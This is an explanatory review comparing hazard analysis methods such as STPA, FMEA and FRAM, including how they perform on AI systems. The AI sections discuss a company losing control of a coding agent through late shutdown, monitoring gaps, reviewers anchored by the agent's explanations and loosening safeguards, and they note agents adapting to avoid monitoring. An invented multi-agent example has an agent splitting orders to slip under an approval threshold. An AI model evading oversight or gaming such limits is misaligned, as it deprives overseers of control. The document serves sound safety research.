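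EPRI and Sandia's conclusion is more even-handed than those of the aircraft and fertilizer studies. Unlike those studies, however, they rated what the methods can do, and a high rating doesn't show that an ordinary team would find more hazards. Teikari (2014) likewise compared fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA for nuclear controls by reviewing the methods and example cases.

EPRI later relied more on STPA. In *Risk informed design*, a 2022 presentation for EPRI, Gibson calls it "an efficient and proven method" and says EPRI evaluated it in several workshops and experiments. EPRI's procedure now uses STPA to identify hazards and their causes. The transcript of the 2013 meeting lists a John Thomas among EPRI's representatives, presumably the co-author of the handbook, so EPRI's work was not fully independent of STPA's developers either.

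### Four models of one near miss

In 1995, at a large European airport, an Airbus and a military Hercules were preparing to take off from runways that crossed. The tower cleared the Airbus to take off and the Hercules only to line up on its runway. The Hercules pilot took this as permission to take off and did so. The two crews were on different radio frequencies and did not know about each other. The tower told the Airbus to stop, and as it braked, the Hercules passed about five metres above it.

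Bosse, in *Comparing Modelling Approaches in Aviation Safety*, modelled this incident with an event tree, FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which models how ordinary variation in linked activities can combine into harm), STAMP, and LEADSTO (a language for agent-based models). Two related studies give more detail on what some of these models add.

Bosse and Mogles, in *Studying Aviation Incidents by Agent-based Simulation and Analysis*, built a LEADSTO model with five agents: the tower, the two pilots and the two aircraft. Under the rule that describes the misunderstanding, a pilot who receives one instruction while strongly expecting a similar one will believe that the expected instruction was given. Bosse and Mogles suggest that the Hercules pilot had grown used to receiving both permissions almost together at this airport.

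They ran three versions. In the first, which included the false expectation, both aircraft began to take off and the tower stopped the Airbus in time, as in 1995. In the second, the false expectation was removed and the Hercules waited. In the third, the pilot made the same mistake but take-off happened faster, so the tower noticed too late and the aircraft collided.

Bosse and Mogles then traced the cause of the near miss by checking a series of statements against the simulation. The statement "No two aircraft take off at the same time on crossing runways" was false. That could be because the tower had cleared both aircraft or one had left without clearance, and in the simulation, the Hercules had none. Its pilot believed he had permission, so the error lay between what the tower said and what he believed. They arranged these statements in a tree of AND relations and searched it from the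 top, much as an analyst would search a fault tree. The simulation added the times, which determined whether the mistake ended in a near miss or a collision.

But Bosse and Mogles already knew about the misunderstanding from an interview with a retired airline pilot, and they wrote a rule to reproduce it. The simulation's new finding was that a collision was possible if events moved slightly faster.

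Mogles, Padget and Bosse (2018), in *Systemic approaches to incident analysis in aviation*, compared STAMP and the agent-based model with an institutional model, which represents the formal rules on who may do what and when. Their poster, *Contrasting STAMP and formal systemic approaches for incident analysis in aviation*, includes these ratings:

| | STAMP | Agent-based model | Institutional model |
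|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of analysis | ++ (all levels) | − (individuals) | − (middle level) |
| Change over time | − | ++ | + |
| Emergent behaviour | − | ++ | + |
| Amount of training | + | − | − |
| Suggested use | Main method | In addition | In addition |

The agent-based and institutional models also place the start of the trouble at different moments. In the agent-based model, it starts when the Hercules pilot misunderstands his clearance. In the institutional model, two aircraft lining up on crossing runways counts as a conflict, even before either begins to take off. An airline might respond to the agent-based model by changing how pilots confirm a clearance, while an airport might respond to the institutional model by changing when the tower lets aircraft line up. The STAMP diagram extends up from the pilots through the controllers and the airport to the transport ministry and international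 bodies.

The ratings are opinions about a single incident whose outcome everyone knew, and two of the three raters had built the agent-based model themselves. That makes their recommendation of STAMP as the main method, with their own as an addition, more persuasive. They also seem to have changed their minds about STAMP. In 2013, Bosse and Mogles objected that its organisational perspective made it hard to analyse individual pilots and controllers, but the poster gives it the top rating for covering all levels.

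### Which causes do teams miss?

In the aircraft and fertilizer comparisons, teams using the older methods missed similar kinds of cause, such as software that correctly follows a wrong or incomplete specification and people acting on mistaken beliefs about what the automation is doing. In the fertilizer study, they also missed conflicts between controllers, as well as common causes that defeat backups. Timing also mattered in the runway simulations, including those by Stroeve and colleagues, because alerts often came too late to help.

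The agreement between the aircraft and fertilizer studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Thomas was an author of one and apparently of the other. The two comparisons that did not involve STPA's developers had less clear results. In Stuttgart, the STPA groups covered more types of requirement than the fault-tree groups but only slightly more than the FMEA groups. Sulaman and colleagues found little difference between STPA and FMEA when their FMEA included prompts about software and interfaces. This suggests that teams using older methods miss software and interface causes partly because nothing prompts them to look, not only because the notation has no place for them.

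The evidence on what STPA teams miss is much thinner. In Stuttgart, their reports left out two to four of every ten types of requirement. If groups using other methods found those types in the same systems, that would contradict, at least for beginners, Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds every cause the older methods find. The coverage figures don't show whether this happened, because the list of types may have been the same for all three systems, and some types may have come up in only one of them. Merrett and colleagues compared STPA with a bow-tie and reported hazards that only STPA revealed, but their study doesn't settle the question either, because it was not designed to look for hazards that only the bow-tie revealed.

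None of these studies tested interacting autonomous AI agents. Most dealt with conventional automation, such as brakes, doors and valves, under a single operator or company. The aircraft collision-warning system comes closer because it must respond to another aircraft, but the students analysed it as equipment that advises a pilot. The runway incident involves several decision-makers with different beliefs, but they are people who all want to avoid a crash.

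The comparisons are therefore most relevant to the test hazards that resemble problems in conventional automation. In the fertilizer study, the HAZOP team did not adequately consider common causes, which is relevant to the shared error, and neglected missing feedback, which is relevant to the agent's influence over its supervisor. The runway studies are relevant to late correction. No comparison included anything like sustained high prices, and none covered a long enough period to show a system's supervision loosening.

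A simulated market would make a better test, because the researchers could plant the seven hazards and know what there was to find. They could assign teams to methods at random and count how many teams reported each hazard. Suppose 30% of fault-tree teams and 70% of STPA teams would notice the price spiral. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 24 teams per method, whereas the Stuttgart experiment had three reports per method.

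## Do results depend more on the notation or on the analyst?

Researchers can test how much an analysis depends on the analyst by having several analysts use one method on the same system, or by having one analyst repeat an analysis some weeks later. They have rarely done either for methods that model whole organisations. Salmon, Read and colleagues (2020) report in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that two researchers challenged the field in 1999 to prove that its methods work as claimed, and that more than two decades later there had been little response.

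### How researchers score an analysis

A method is reliable if repeating the analysis gives the same result, whether the same analyst or a different one does it. It is valid if its results match an external criterion, which in most of these studies is an analysis by experts. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten analysts who all draw the boundary around seller A will all wrongly conclude that the market has no price spiral.

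Suppose seller A's control structure has ten commands. With STPA's four questions for each, there are 40 possible unsafe control actions, and experts judge ten of them to be real hazards. Two analysts then go through the same 40:

| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (H): the analyst and the experts both list it | 6 | 9 |
| Misses (M): only the experts list it | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms (FA): only the analyst lists it | 6 | 21 |
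| Correct rejections (CR): neither lists it | 24 | 9 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

For analyst 1, this is (6 × 24 − 6 × 4) / √(12 × 10 × 30 × 28), or about 0.38. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship between the two lists. Analyst 2 found more of the hazards but scores lower, because a list of 30 of the 40 entries gives a designer little information. To measure reliability instead of validity, researchers replace the experts' analysis with a second one.

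The score also depends on how many wrong answers the analyst could have chosen. If the control structure had 100 commands and analyst 1 had the same hits, misses and false alarms, the extra correct rejections would raise the score to 0.54. Comparing methods that offer analysts different numbers of options therefore requires some care.

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) scored STPA this way, alongside two network-based methods. In EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links), analysts draw networks of tasks, people and information, then ask what happens if a link breaks. In Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System), they list the risks in each task, then look for emergent risks, which arise when the listed risks interact.

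STPA produced the most risks, but its longer lists brought no detectable gain in accuracy. Reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods. The differences between methods were not statistically significant, though this does not rule out a real difference. The study measured how far analysts agreed with their own earlier work, not with each other.

Methods with equal scores can also lead analysts to different hazards. If analysts find five of a system's ten hazards with one method and the other five with another, both methods have a hit rate of 50%.

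### Is the experts' list correct?

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the analyses of two groups of participants with an expert analysis that Dallat and Salmon had written and other specialists had reviewed. Individuals in both groups did poorly. However, experts who examined the participants' false alarms found that these might be credible risks.

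This makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose three of analyst 1's six false alarms are real hazards that the experts overlooked. After the experts add them to the list, analyst 1 has nine hits and three false alarms, and the score rises from 0.38 to 0.59 although the analysis has not changed. If the experts also added hazards that other participants had found, analyst 1 would have more misses and the score would fall again.

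There may be no final list to compare against, then, only one that grows as other capable people examine the system. A validity score measures agreement with the particular experts who wrote the list. If the experts for the market had thought only about errors, an analyst who wrote "neither agent undercuts the other" would have been marked down for identifying one of the market's most realistic hazards. But "credible" is an easy standard to meet. Few risks are impossible, and an expert may find it easier to accept a listed risk than to rule it out, so the result doesn't show that every supposed false alarm was a real hazard.

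Net-HARMS did no better with hospital risks. In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon, King and colleagues (2023) trained 67 healthcare practitioners to use it to analyse the task of giving patients medication. The practitioners' analyses had poor validity against an expert analysis, both for risks in single tasks and for emergent risks. Net-HARMS includes an explicit prompt to look for emergent risks, but the prompt and some training were apparently not enough for valid results. Salmon helped develop Net-HARMS, which makes the poor result easier to believe.

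### Pooling several analysts

When Dallat and colleagues combined the participants' analyses, validity improved significantly. In the thesis *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (2018), Dallat likewise concludes that using several analysts is central to finding the most credible risks.

Pooling analysts' lists catches more hazards but also adds false alarms. Suppose each of ten analysts has a 30% chance of noticing any given hazard and a 5% chance of wrongly listing any given harmless entry. With ten hazards and 30 harmless entries, one analyst will list an average of three hazards and 1.5 false alarms. If all ten work independently, the chance that everyone misses a given hazard is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the pooled list will contain an average of 9.7 hazards. It will also contain about 12 false alarms, which is more than half of its entries.

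The firm could keep only the entries that at least two analysts listed. That would leave a much better list, with about 8.5 hazards and 2.6 false alarms, but it would discard anything only one analyst noticed. This might include the hazard found by multiplying the two sellers' pricing factors.

The calculation assumes that the analysts miss different hazards. People with the same training may miss the same ones, and a tenth analyst who draws the same system boundary as the other nine finds little that they missed.

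### One accident, several analyses

Researchers have also tested methods for explaining accidents that have already happened. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared participants' analyses with an expert one for three methods:

- AcciMap, in which analysts place the contributory factors at different levels of a system and draw links between them
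- STAMP-CAST, which applies the accident model behind STPA to a past accident
- AcciNet, in which analysts assign the factors to a network of tasks

All three achieved similar, moderate validity, which Hulme and colleagues judged unsatisfactory.

The same group then measured reliability in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty safety researchers and practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. They used all three methods, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. To measure agreement between people, the group compared every pair among ten of the more experienced participants.

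| MCC | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With AcciMap and AcciNet, each analyst's two analyses, done four weeks apart, agreed more with each other than with other people's, as we would expect if each analyst had a personal way of seeing the accident. This was not the case with STAMP-CAST. Much of the apparent disagreement between analysts may therefore come from each analyst's own inconsistency. However, some of the change between the two analyses could be learning, because everyone was trained again before the second one.

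When analysts repeated an AcciMap analysis, they put an average of 76% of the factors at the same level as before but reproduced only 36% of the links between factors. Between different analysts, median agreement was 57% for levels and 27% for links. Analysts were least consistent about how one factor affects another, which is what they most need to get right when looking for emergent hazards among interacting agents.

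Analysts agreed with one another more when they used STAMP-CAST, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the control structure and a simple set of categories may have helped. Participants also had fewer contributory factors to deal with in STAMP-CAST (17) than in AcciMap (37) or AcciNet (35). Only two of the 30 participants rated their own expertise in STAMP-CAST as medium or high, although the paper's abstract calls the participants expert analysts.

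All these figures probably overstate how well the methods perform. The researchers gave everyone the contributory factors, the control structure and the task network, which a team doing a hazard analysis has to work out for itself. They acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own models.

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The teams had started from scratch. The two STAMP studies shared 65% of their causal factors and the two AcciMap studies shared 38%, but the overlap between methods was as low as 8%.

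This looks like strong evidence that the method matters, though some of the gap may come from wording. An AcciMap team might describe a cause as a decision where a STAMP team would describe it as inadequate control, and someone has to judge whether the two match. Also, only two teams used each method, and they were not assigned at random.

Filho and colleagues conclude that a more structured method can make results more reliable. *Towards increased reliability by objectification* proposes another way to add structure: fixed rules for how car makers rate hazards, such as by how severe the harm would be and how well a driver could control the situation. These rules change the procedure but not the notation.

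### Language models as analysts

A language model could remove some of this variation, because an engineer can rerun the same model with the same settings. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues present free software that uses language models to carry out parts of STPA. They tested it on real STPA models made by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy.

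Two models that are accurate on separate tasks may still produce different analyses. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), models from five vendors applied standard STPA to three hardware systems, and thoroughness varied more than threefold between vendors. In the Stuttgart student experiment, the STPA groups' lists were about twice as long as the fault-tree groups'. Thoroughness and list length are different measures, but a firm's choice of model may affect the length of its list at least as much as its choice of method.

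Thoroughness can also mislead. In one analysis from the same paper, a program created a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. Claude Opus 4.8 filled in all 156 slots and marked none as "not applicable". The coverage table therefore shows no gaps, but an analyst who called everything hazardous would produce the same table, so readers can't tell from it which entries, if any, are harmless. The run also used a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, at which a model picks the most likely next word. These settings should make the result easy to reproduce, but they don't make it more accurate.

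The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o, judge five runs. Over 270 judgements, its agreement with the original scoring had a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both had said yes half the time, they would have agreed on about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4o's judgements supported one of the paper's main comparisons but gave different absolute counts, so the number of findings in an analysis can depend on which model counts them.

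People are not obviously better than language models. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about choosing maintenance actions for industrial equipment, agreement among nine human participants had a kappa of 0.40. All nine failed the same 12 questions, which the people who wrote the rules had labelled entry-level. At least three-quarters of the 29 language models tested answered five of those 12 correctly. Choosing a repair is a different task from finding hazards, but the result suggests that people and models make partly different mistakes. If so, a pool that includes both would miss less.

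Pooling several models may help less. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) compared ratings of text summaries and found that models generally agreed more with each other than with people. Sometimes a model rated a summary as completely aligned with the original responses when a person had noticed that the summary left things out. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A seller that used one base model to set prices, check them and analyse the hazards could get the same misreading in all three tasks.

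### Separating the method from the team

The studies suggest two sources of variation:

| Study | Same method, different analysts or occasions | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Filho and colleagues | 65% overlap with STAMP, 38% with AcciMap | Overlap as low as 8% |
| Hulme and colleagues (2022) | Weak to moderate agreement with the analyst's own earlier work | No significant difference in reliability or validity |
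| *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* | MCC of 0.47 to 0.49 for one analyst, 0.31 to 0.49 between analysts | Analysts agreed more with STAMP-CAST |
| *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | More than threefold difference between vendors | None in this comparison, which used only STPA |

The results make it likely that the method affects which causes a team writes down, while the accuracy of the list depends heavily on who writes it and when. The evidence for the method's effect is weaker because it comes mainly from four studies of one ferry.

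A study with one team per method can't separate the effect of the notation from the effect of the analysts. Suppose that three typical STPA teams would find 8, 12 and 16 hazards in the market, and three typical fault-tree teams would find 4, 8 and 12. The STPA teams would find four more hazards on average. But a researcher who picked one team of each kind at random would have a one-in-three chance of seeing a tie or a win for fault trees, and could also see STPA win by 12. The researcher couldn't tell from the two totals how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the teams. The fertilizer plant comparison has this weakness, however skilled its teams were.

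Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty in human reliability analysis, where analysts predict how likely operators are to make mistakes. An international study compared predictions from many methods with the behaviour of real crews in a simulator, but only one of the methods was applied by more than one team. Forester, Dang and colleagues describe a later American study, published in full as *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (2016), in which several teams applied each method, so the researchers could compare teams as well as methods. Both studies also had a better criterion than an expert's list, because the researchers could check the predictions against what the crews did.

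A similar experiment on hazard analysis could use the simulated market with planted hazards and randomly assigned teams. Each team would also have to analyse a second system, to show how much its results vary between analyses. Having every team use every method would need fewer people, but a team that has learned to ask whether a command could come too late would still have that question in mind when using fault trees.

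To separate the effect of the notation from that of the procedure, the researchers would need four groups instead of two. Half the teams would draw a fault tree and half a control structure, and half of each would also get STPA's four questions. If teams with the questions found the late correction whichever diagram they drew, the questions would explain the result. If teams that drew a control structure noticed that the supervisor's only information comes from the agent, with or without the questions, that result would be due to the notation.

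Researchers could first run this experiment cheaply with language models. Testing five models with two notations and two sets of prompts, with 20 runs of each combination, would produce 400 analyses, enough to estimate how much each factor affects those models' results. Researchers would still need human teams to learn whether people respond to the diagrams the same way.

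## What has changing the method revealed in AI systems?

Few researchers have applied more than one hazard analysis method to the same AI system. The fullest attempt is by Carlucci and colleagues, who applied three methods to the coding agent in their generic AI company. They asked how the company could lose control of the agent, so that people could no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt its changes in time to prevent serious harm.

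In the scenario, the company monitors the agent, and people normally review its code before it joins the shared codebase. At least some agents run in sandboxes (restricted environments that limit what a program can reach), and staff can report concerns. The team looked for ways control could fail despite these safeguards.

### Commands that nobody owns

Engineers normally apply STECA to a concept of operations, an early document describing who will run a system, what they may do and what information they will get. AI companies don't publish one, so the team wrote its own from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and laws in California and the European Union.

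In a first pass, the team built a control structure from this document and marked each part as stated, implied or absent. They assumed the company follows standard industry practices, but where they found nothing in the documents about who governs something, they recorded a gap. This pass produced about 50 items. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each as supported, violated or unknown. An "unknown" is something a company would have to disclose before an outsider could check it.

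The documents name no person or team for four tasks: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, pausing or restricting the agent, and reporting incidents. They also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules, including access controls and sandboxes, without saying who writes the rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so nobody in the published structure would notice the rules as a whole becoming looser.

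Gaps like these are easy to see in a control structure because every command needs a controller, so a command without an owner leaves an empty box. But the team's STPA model of the same company puts all oversight into one box, "Safety and Security Oversight", so every oversight command appears to have an owner. The STECA findings therefore depended on the rule against filling gaps at least as much as on the control-structure notation.

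Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a task with no owner in public documents may still have one inside the company. They consider the lack of a publicly named owner more serious for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because California law requires both and outsiders should be able to check that somebody is doing them.

### Commands that come too late

With STPA, the team listed six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the deployed model can do. The team turned this into two constraints. The company must keep its safeguards matched to the model's capabilities, and if it finds a mismatch, it must improve the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

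The question about timing produced the scenario in which the shutdown comes too late. The team suggested that the warning might reach the oversight staff late, or that the staff might know what to do but be held up by the company's decision procedure. These two causes match the two delays in seller A's price freeze.

Testing the model alone would not reveal either delay, because both come from how the company organises its work. The finding was not unique to STPA, since the STECA items also include the question of whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast the agent acts. Some overlap is expected because the two methods share a notation.

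### Decline without any failure

FRAM has a different notation. Its basic unit is a function, which is an activity such as reviewing code. The analyst describes each function by up to six aspects:

- input: what starts the activity, or what the activity changes
- output: the result
- precondition: what must be true before the activity starts
- resource: what the activity uses up
- control: what regulates the activity
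- time: any limits on when it happens or how long it takes

The analyst draws a line between two functions when the output of one serves the other in a role such as input or control. The analyst then considers how each output varies in ordinary work, and what could happen if several varied at once while all stayed within acceptable limits.

The team drew four working functions: a developer uses the agent, the agent writes code, the company integrates the code, and the company monitors the agent. Two background functions provide infrastructure and set policy. From this diagram, the team derived four patterns:

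| Pattern | What happens | What the diagram shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Several controls loosen a little, under the same pressures | One policy function regulates all four working functions |
| Model swap | A new model behaves differently from the one the monitoring was set up for | Monitoring depends on the agent's output |
| Codebase saturation | The agent's past code becomes the standard for judging its new code | A loop runs from the agent's output back to its input |
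| Anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code | Code and explanation reach the reviewer together |

Correlated drift could matter because the effects of weakening several checks multiply. Suppose automated tests, human reviewers and monitoring each miss one bad change in ten. If their misses are independent, one bad change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check loosens until it misses two in ten, eight in 1,000 get past. That is eight times as many, although each check misses only twice as many as before. If the checks also begin to miss the same changes, the share that gets past all three could approach two in ten.

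As with the exemptions at seller A, there may be no single unsafe command for an analyst to find with STPA. FRAM prompts the analyst to consider several acceptable variations together. But the diagram contains none of the numbers in the calculation, so it can suggest that drift is possible but not how fast it happens.

The team also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards in the scenario and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality management. This is reassuring, because a method that treated every line on a diagram as a hazard would not be very useful.

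FRAM suited the coding agent poorly in some ways. Its users are supposed to observe how people actually do their work, but the team had only documents about how the work should happen. FRAM also normally treats technology as steady, which AI agents are not, so the team had to override that assumption. And it assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid monitoring.

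### How much was due to the method?

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the three methods complement each other, and the methods did produce different kinds of findings. But one team carried out all three analyses, once each, from overlapping public sources, and modelled the company at a different level of detail each time. A second team using STPA with the fifteen controllers of the STECA model might have found some of the missing owners.

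Language models are another possible source of the differences. The team used one to help parse the concept of operations and check findings against the sources. For STPA, one model proposed loss scenarios and a separate instance grouped them. For FRAM, a model helped identify connections between functions and suggested patterns. The team warns that this help could have skewed which possibilities they considered. A language model has presumably been trained on many texts about reviewers who trust automation too much, so it might suggest the anchored review regardless of which diagram it was given.

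The study also can't show what the older methods would have missed, because the team never ran them. The team rejected them on principle, citing Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), an early review of techniques from other safety-critical industries. One objection to HAZOP was that it assumes a clear design intent rather than adversarial dynamics, but the team says FRAM doesn't handle an adversarial agent either.

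A bow-tie might have done better than the team expected. An analyst who drew "pause the agent" as a barrier and applied the CCPS rules would have to ask who decides when to pause it, and the public documents name nobody. The rule on independence would also give the analyst reason to doubt a reviewer who relies on the agent's explanation. This doesn't prove that a bow-tie team would have found either problem, but it would be fairly easy to test, because the concept of operations is in the paper's appendix and a new team could work from it without reading the findings.

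The hazards remain unconfirmed. The team chose not to rank them because the public record has too little information on how often such events happen. The findings are best treated as a list of things for a company to check.

### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

An earlier study used two methods that differ more in their notation. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image software. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such systems. The lead author carried out both analyses for three parts of the process, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented.

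| Part of the process | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are probably a coincidence, and they illustrate how little such counts show. The FMEA covered 12 steps or functions and the STPA covered 13 commands, so the analyst recorded about four problems per item in both. Including a few more steps or commands would have changed the totals.

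The contents overlapped too. Both methods led to the concern that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including words from particular social groups, and that the product would then serve artists from those groups badly. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send its filtering rules to the product team too late. STPA also suggested that the product team might choose unsuitable settings for the image model because it never saw the results of the filter that checks finished images. Both findings concern communication between teams, which the control structure showed because the analyst had drawn the teams as controllers.

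However, the FMEA of the training data used six filtering steps from a published description of a Google image model, which left out the teams' discussions. If the analyst had added "agree the filtering rules" as a seventh step, agreeing them too late would have been an obvious failure mode. The two analyses of the film-maker differed in a similar way. The STPA included a client who might state requirements too late. The full list of steps for the FMEA included sharing drafts with the client and using the feedback, but the analyst examined only the three steps between entering a prompt and selecting an image.

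The study shows that people who draw a control structure are likely to think about who tells whom what, and when, but not that FMEA can't include such problems. The researchers present their work as an illustration rather than a complete analysis, and say that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion from the comparison that STPA offers a more structured way to identify sources of harm and accounts for hazards that arise from how a company organises its work. The claim about organisational hazards has better support than the claim about structure, since FMEA also gave the analyst a clear structure to follow. The paper then uses STPA as the basis for PHASE, a hazard analysis method for AI systems.

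### What practitioners thought of the two methods

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier interviews in which 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies gave their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the participant for ten. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

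Participants thought both methods would bring useful structure to their work. They felt that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, while STPA placed the system among the people and other programs around it. But some worried that the arrows in a control structure would oversimplify social relationships. Others could not see how to divide a machine-learning model into functions for FMEA or draw it as a control structure for STPA.

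One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system. A team with this problem would struggle with any notation. Participants also thought STPA would take more training, partly because many already knew methods similar to FMEA.

The interviews are useful evidence about whether companies would adopt the methods, but they provide little evidence about which hazards people would find, because nobody completed an analysis. A notation that people like may not improve their answers, as with component fault trees.

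### From one agent to several

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) kept the STPA control loop and added prompts about AI. Their loop has a human controller and a process that contains an AI system. For each part of the loop, they listed ways the AI could lead to a loss of control. For example, regulators' guidance may be too vague for an operator to turn into a working rule, or the AI may process information much faster than the people overseeing it.

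An engineer can read the resulting table from effect to cause to look for hazards in a particular system, while a regulator can read it from cause to effect to see what a given property of AI might lead to. Using the table changes the method but not the notation, so if the table helps people find more hazards, the prompts will be the reason. Barrett and colleagues also cite earlier work in which analysts used STPA to identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

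This paper does not compare STPA with any other method or claim that its own method is the best. It also excludes interactions among several AI agents, including collusion, from its analysis. Sean Fillingham is an author of both this paper and the coding-agent study, so the two are not fully independent.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with several agents directly. Their report for the Gradient Institute, which the Australian government supported, describes six ways in which a group of language-model agents can fail:

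- one agent's errors spread to the others
- agents misread or lose messages, or talk in circles
- agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs
- agents reinforce each other's mistakes when they should be checking them
- an agent wrongly assumes what another knows or will do
- agents pursue their own targets at the expense of the group

The list covers the shared error well, but the report is limited to agents that one organisation controls, which excludes two rival sellers. Its authors call this restriction a first step and say later work should cover competitive markets.

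One of their examples shows that agents can get into a spiral even within a single firm. A retailer has one agent that tries to keep products in stock and another that tries to limit the money tied up in stock. The first agent orders more, so the second delays the orders. The first then marks everything as critical. The second responds by requiring the chief financial officer's approval for any order over $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets while the firm loses its bulk discounts and profits.

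Different notations would probably draw attention to different parts of this story. An analyst filling in an FMEA table with a row for each agent's task might find no failure. An analyst drawing a control structure might notice that the financial officer never sees the smaller orders. An influence diagram could show why the first agent gains by splitting orders. However, the example is invented, and the report doesn't test any of these notations on it.

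Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems". They recommend moving from simplified scenarios to realistic isolated tests, then a small pilot, then full deployment with monitoring. Even a pilot can mislead, because extra human supervision may hide coordination problems that appear once supervision is reduced.

They suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences from the real world. If agents fail in 2% of runs and the factor is five, the firm would plan for 10%. But if a failure never appears in the simulation, its observed rate is zero, and multiplying by five still gives zero. For rare failures, they recommend deliberately disrupting the system instead of running it more times under normal conditions.

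In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) extend FMEA to cover failures in components, in an agent's working loop, in its conduct, and in the network of agents or its governance. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. They also cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together. They propose broader prompts for FMEA but did not test whether analysts find more hazards with them.

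### The comparison that is missing

Other recent work on AI tends to use one method at a time. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses STPA to identify hazards that arise when agents use software tools, then proposes controls on the flow of information to prevent them. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers asked developers of AI agents to fill in a bow-tie for a risk the developers had already tried to reduce. This is a sensible way to learn about the developers' controls, but it isn't a search for new hazards.

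*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out STPA. The hazards include a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and two parts of one analysis that come from different model versions without anyone noticing. According to the paper, classical STPA never raises such hazards, but that is because analysts normally leave their own tools outside the system boundary. The researchers moved the boundary to include the tool and kept the same notation.

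*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes many techniques side by side, each with a different AI example. The example for preliminary hazard analysis, an early and broad search for problems, is a system for allocating public services, while the example for STPA is a company's process for releasing a language model. The examples show what each technique looks like, but not what one would add to another on the same system.

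The closest recent study to use two methods concerns a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used STPA together with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems. They report that many hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about the state of the system, rather than from broken components. But they used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for unsafe actions during interaction with users, so the methods served different purposes. Both methods also include prompts about actions that come too early or too late, so the timing hazards are not evidence that either method is better.

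No published study appears to have applied two or more of the five main notations to a system of several interacting AI agents and compared the results. Even Carlucci and colleagues used only one of the five, the control structure, alongside FRAM. Their company contains several AI systems, including monitors and a code reviewer, but none of their four FRAM patterns requires two agents to respond to each other's choices.

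Their findings are close to three of the test hazards: late correction, influence on the supervisor and gradual loosening. There is no direct evidence that changing the notation would change what a team finds for the price spiral, sustained high prices or the shared error, although several of these authors warn about the shared error.

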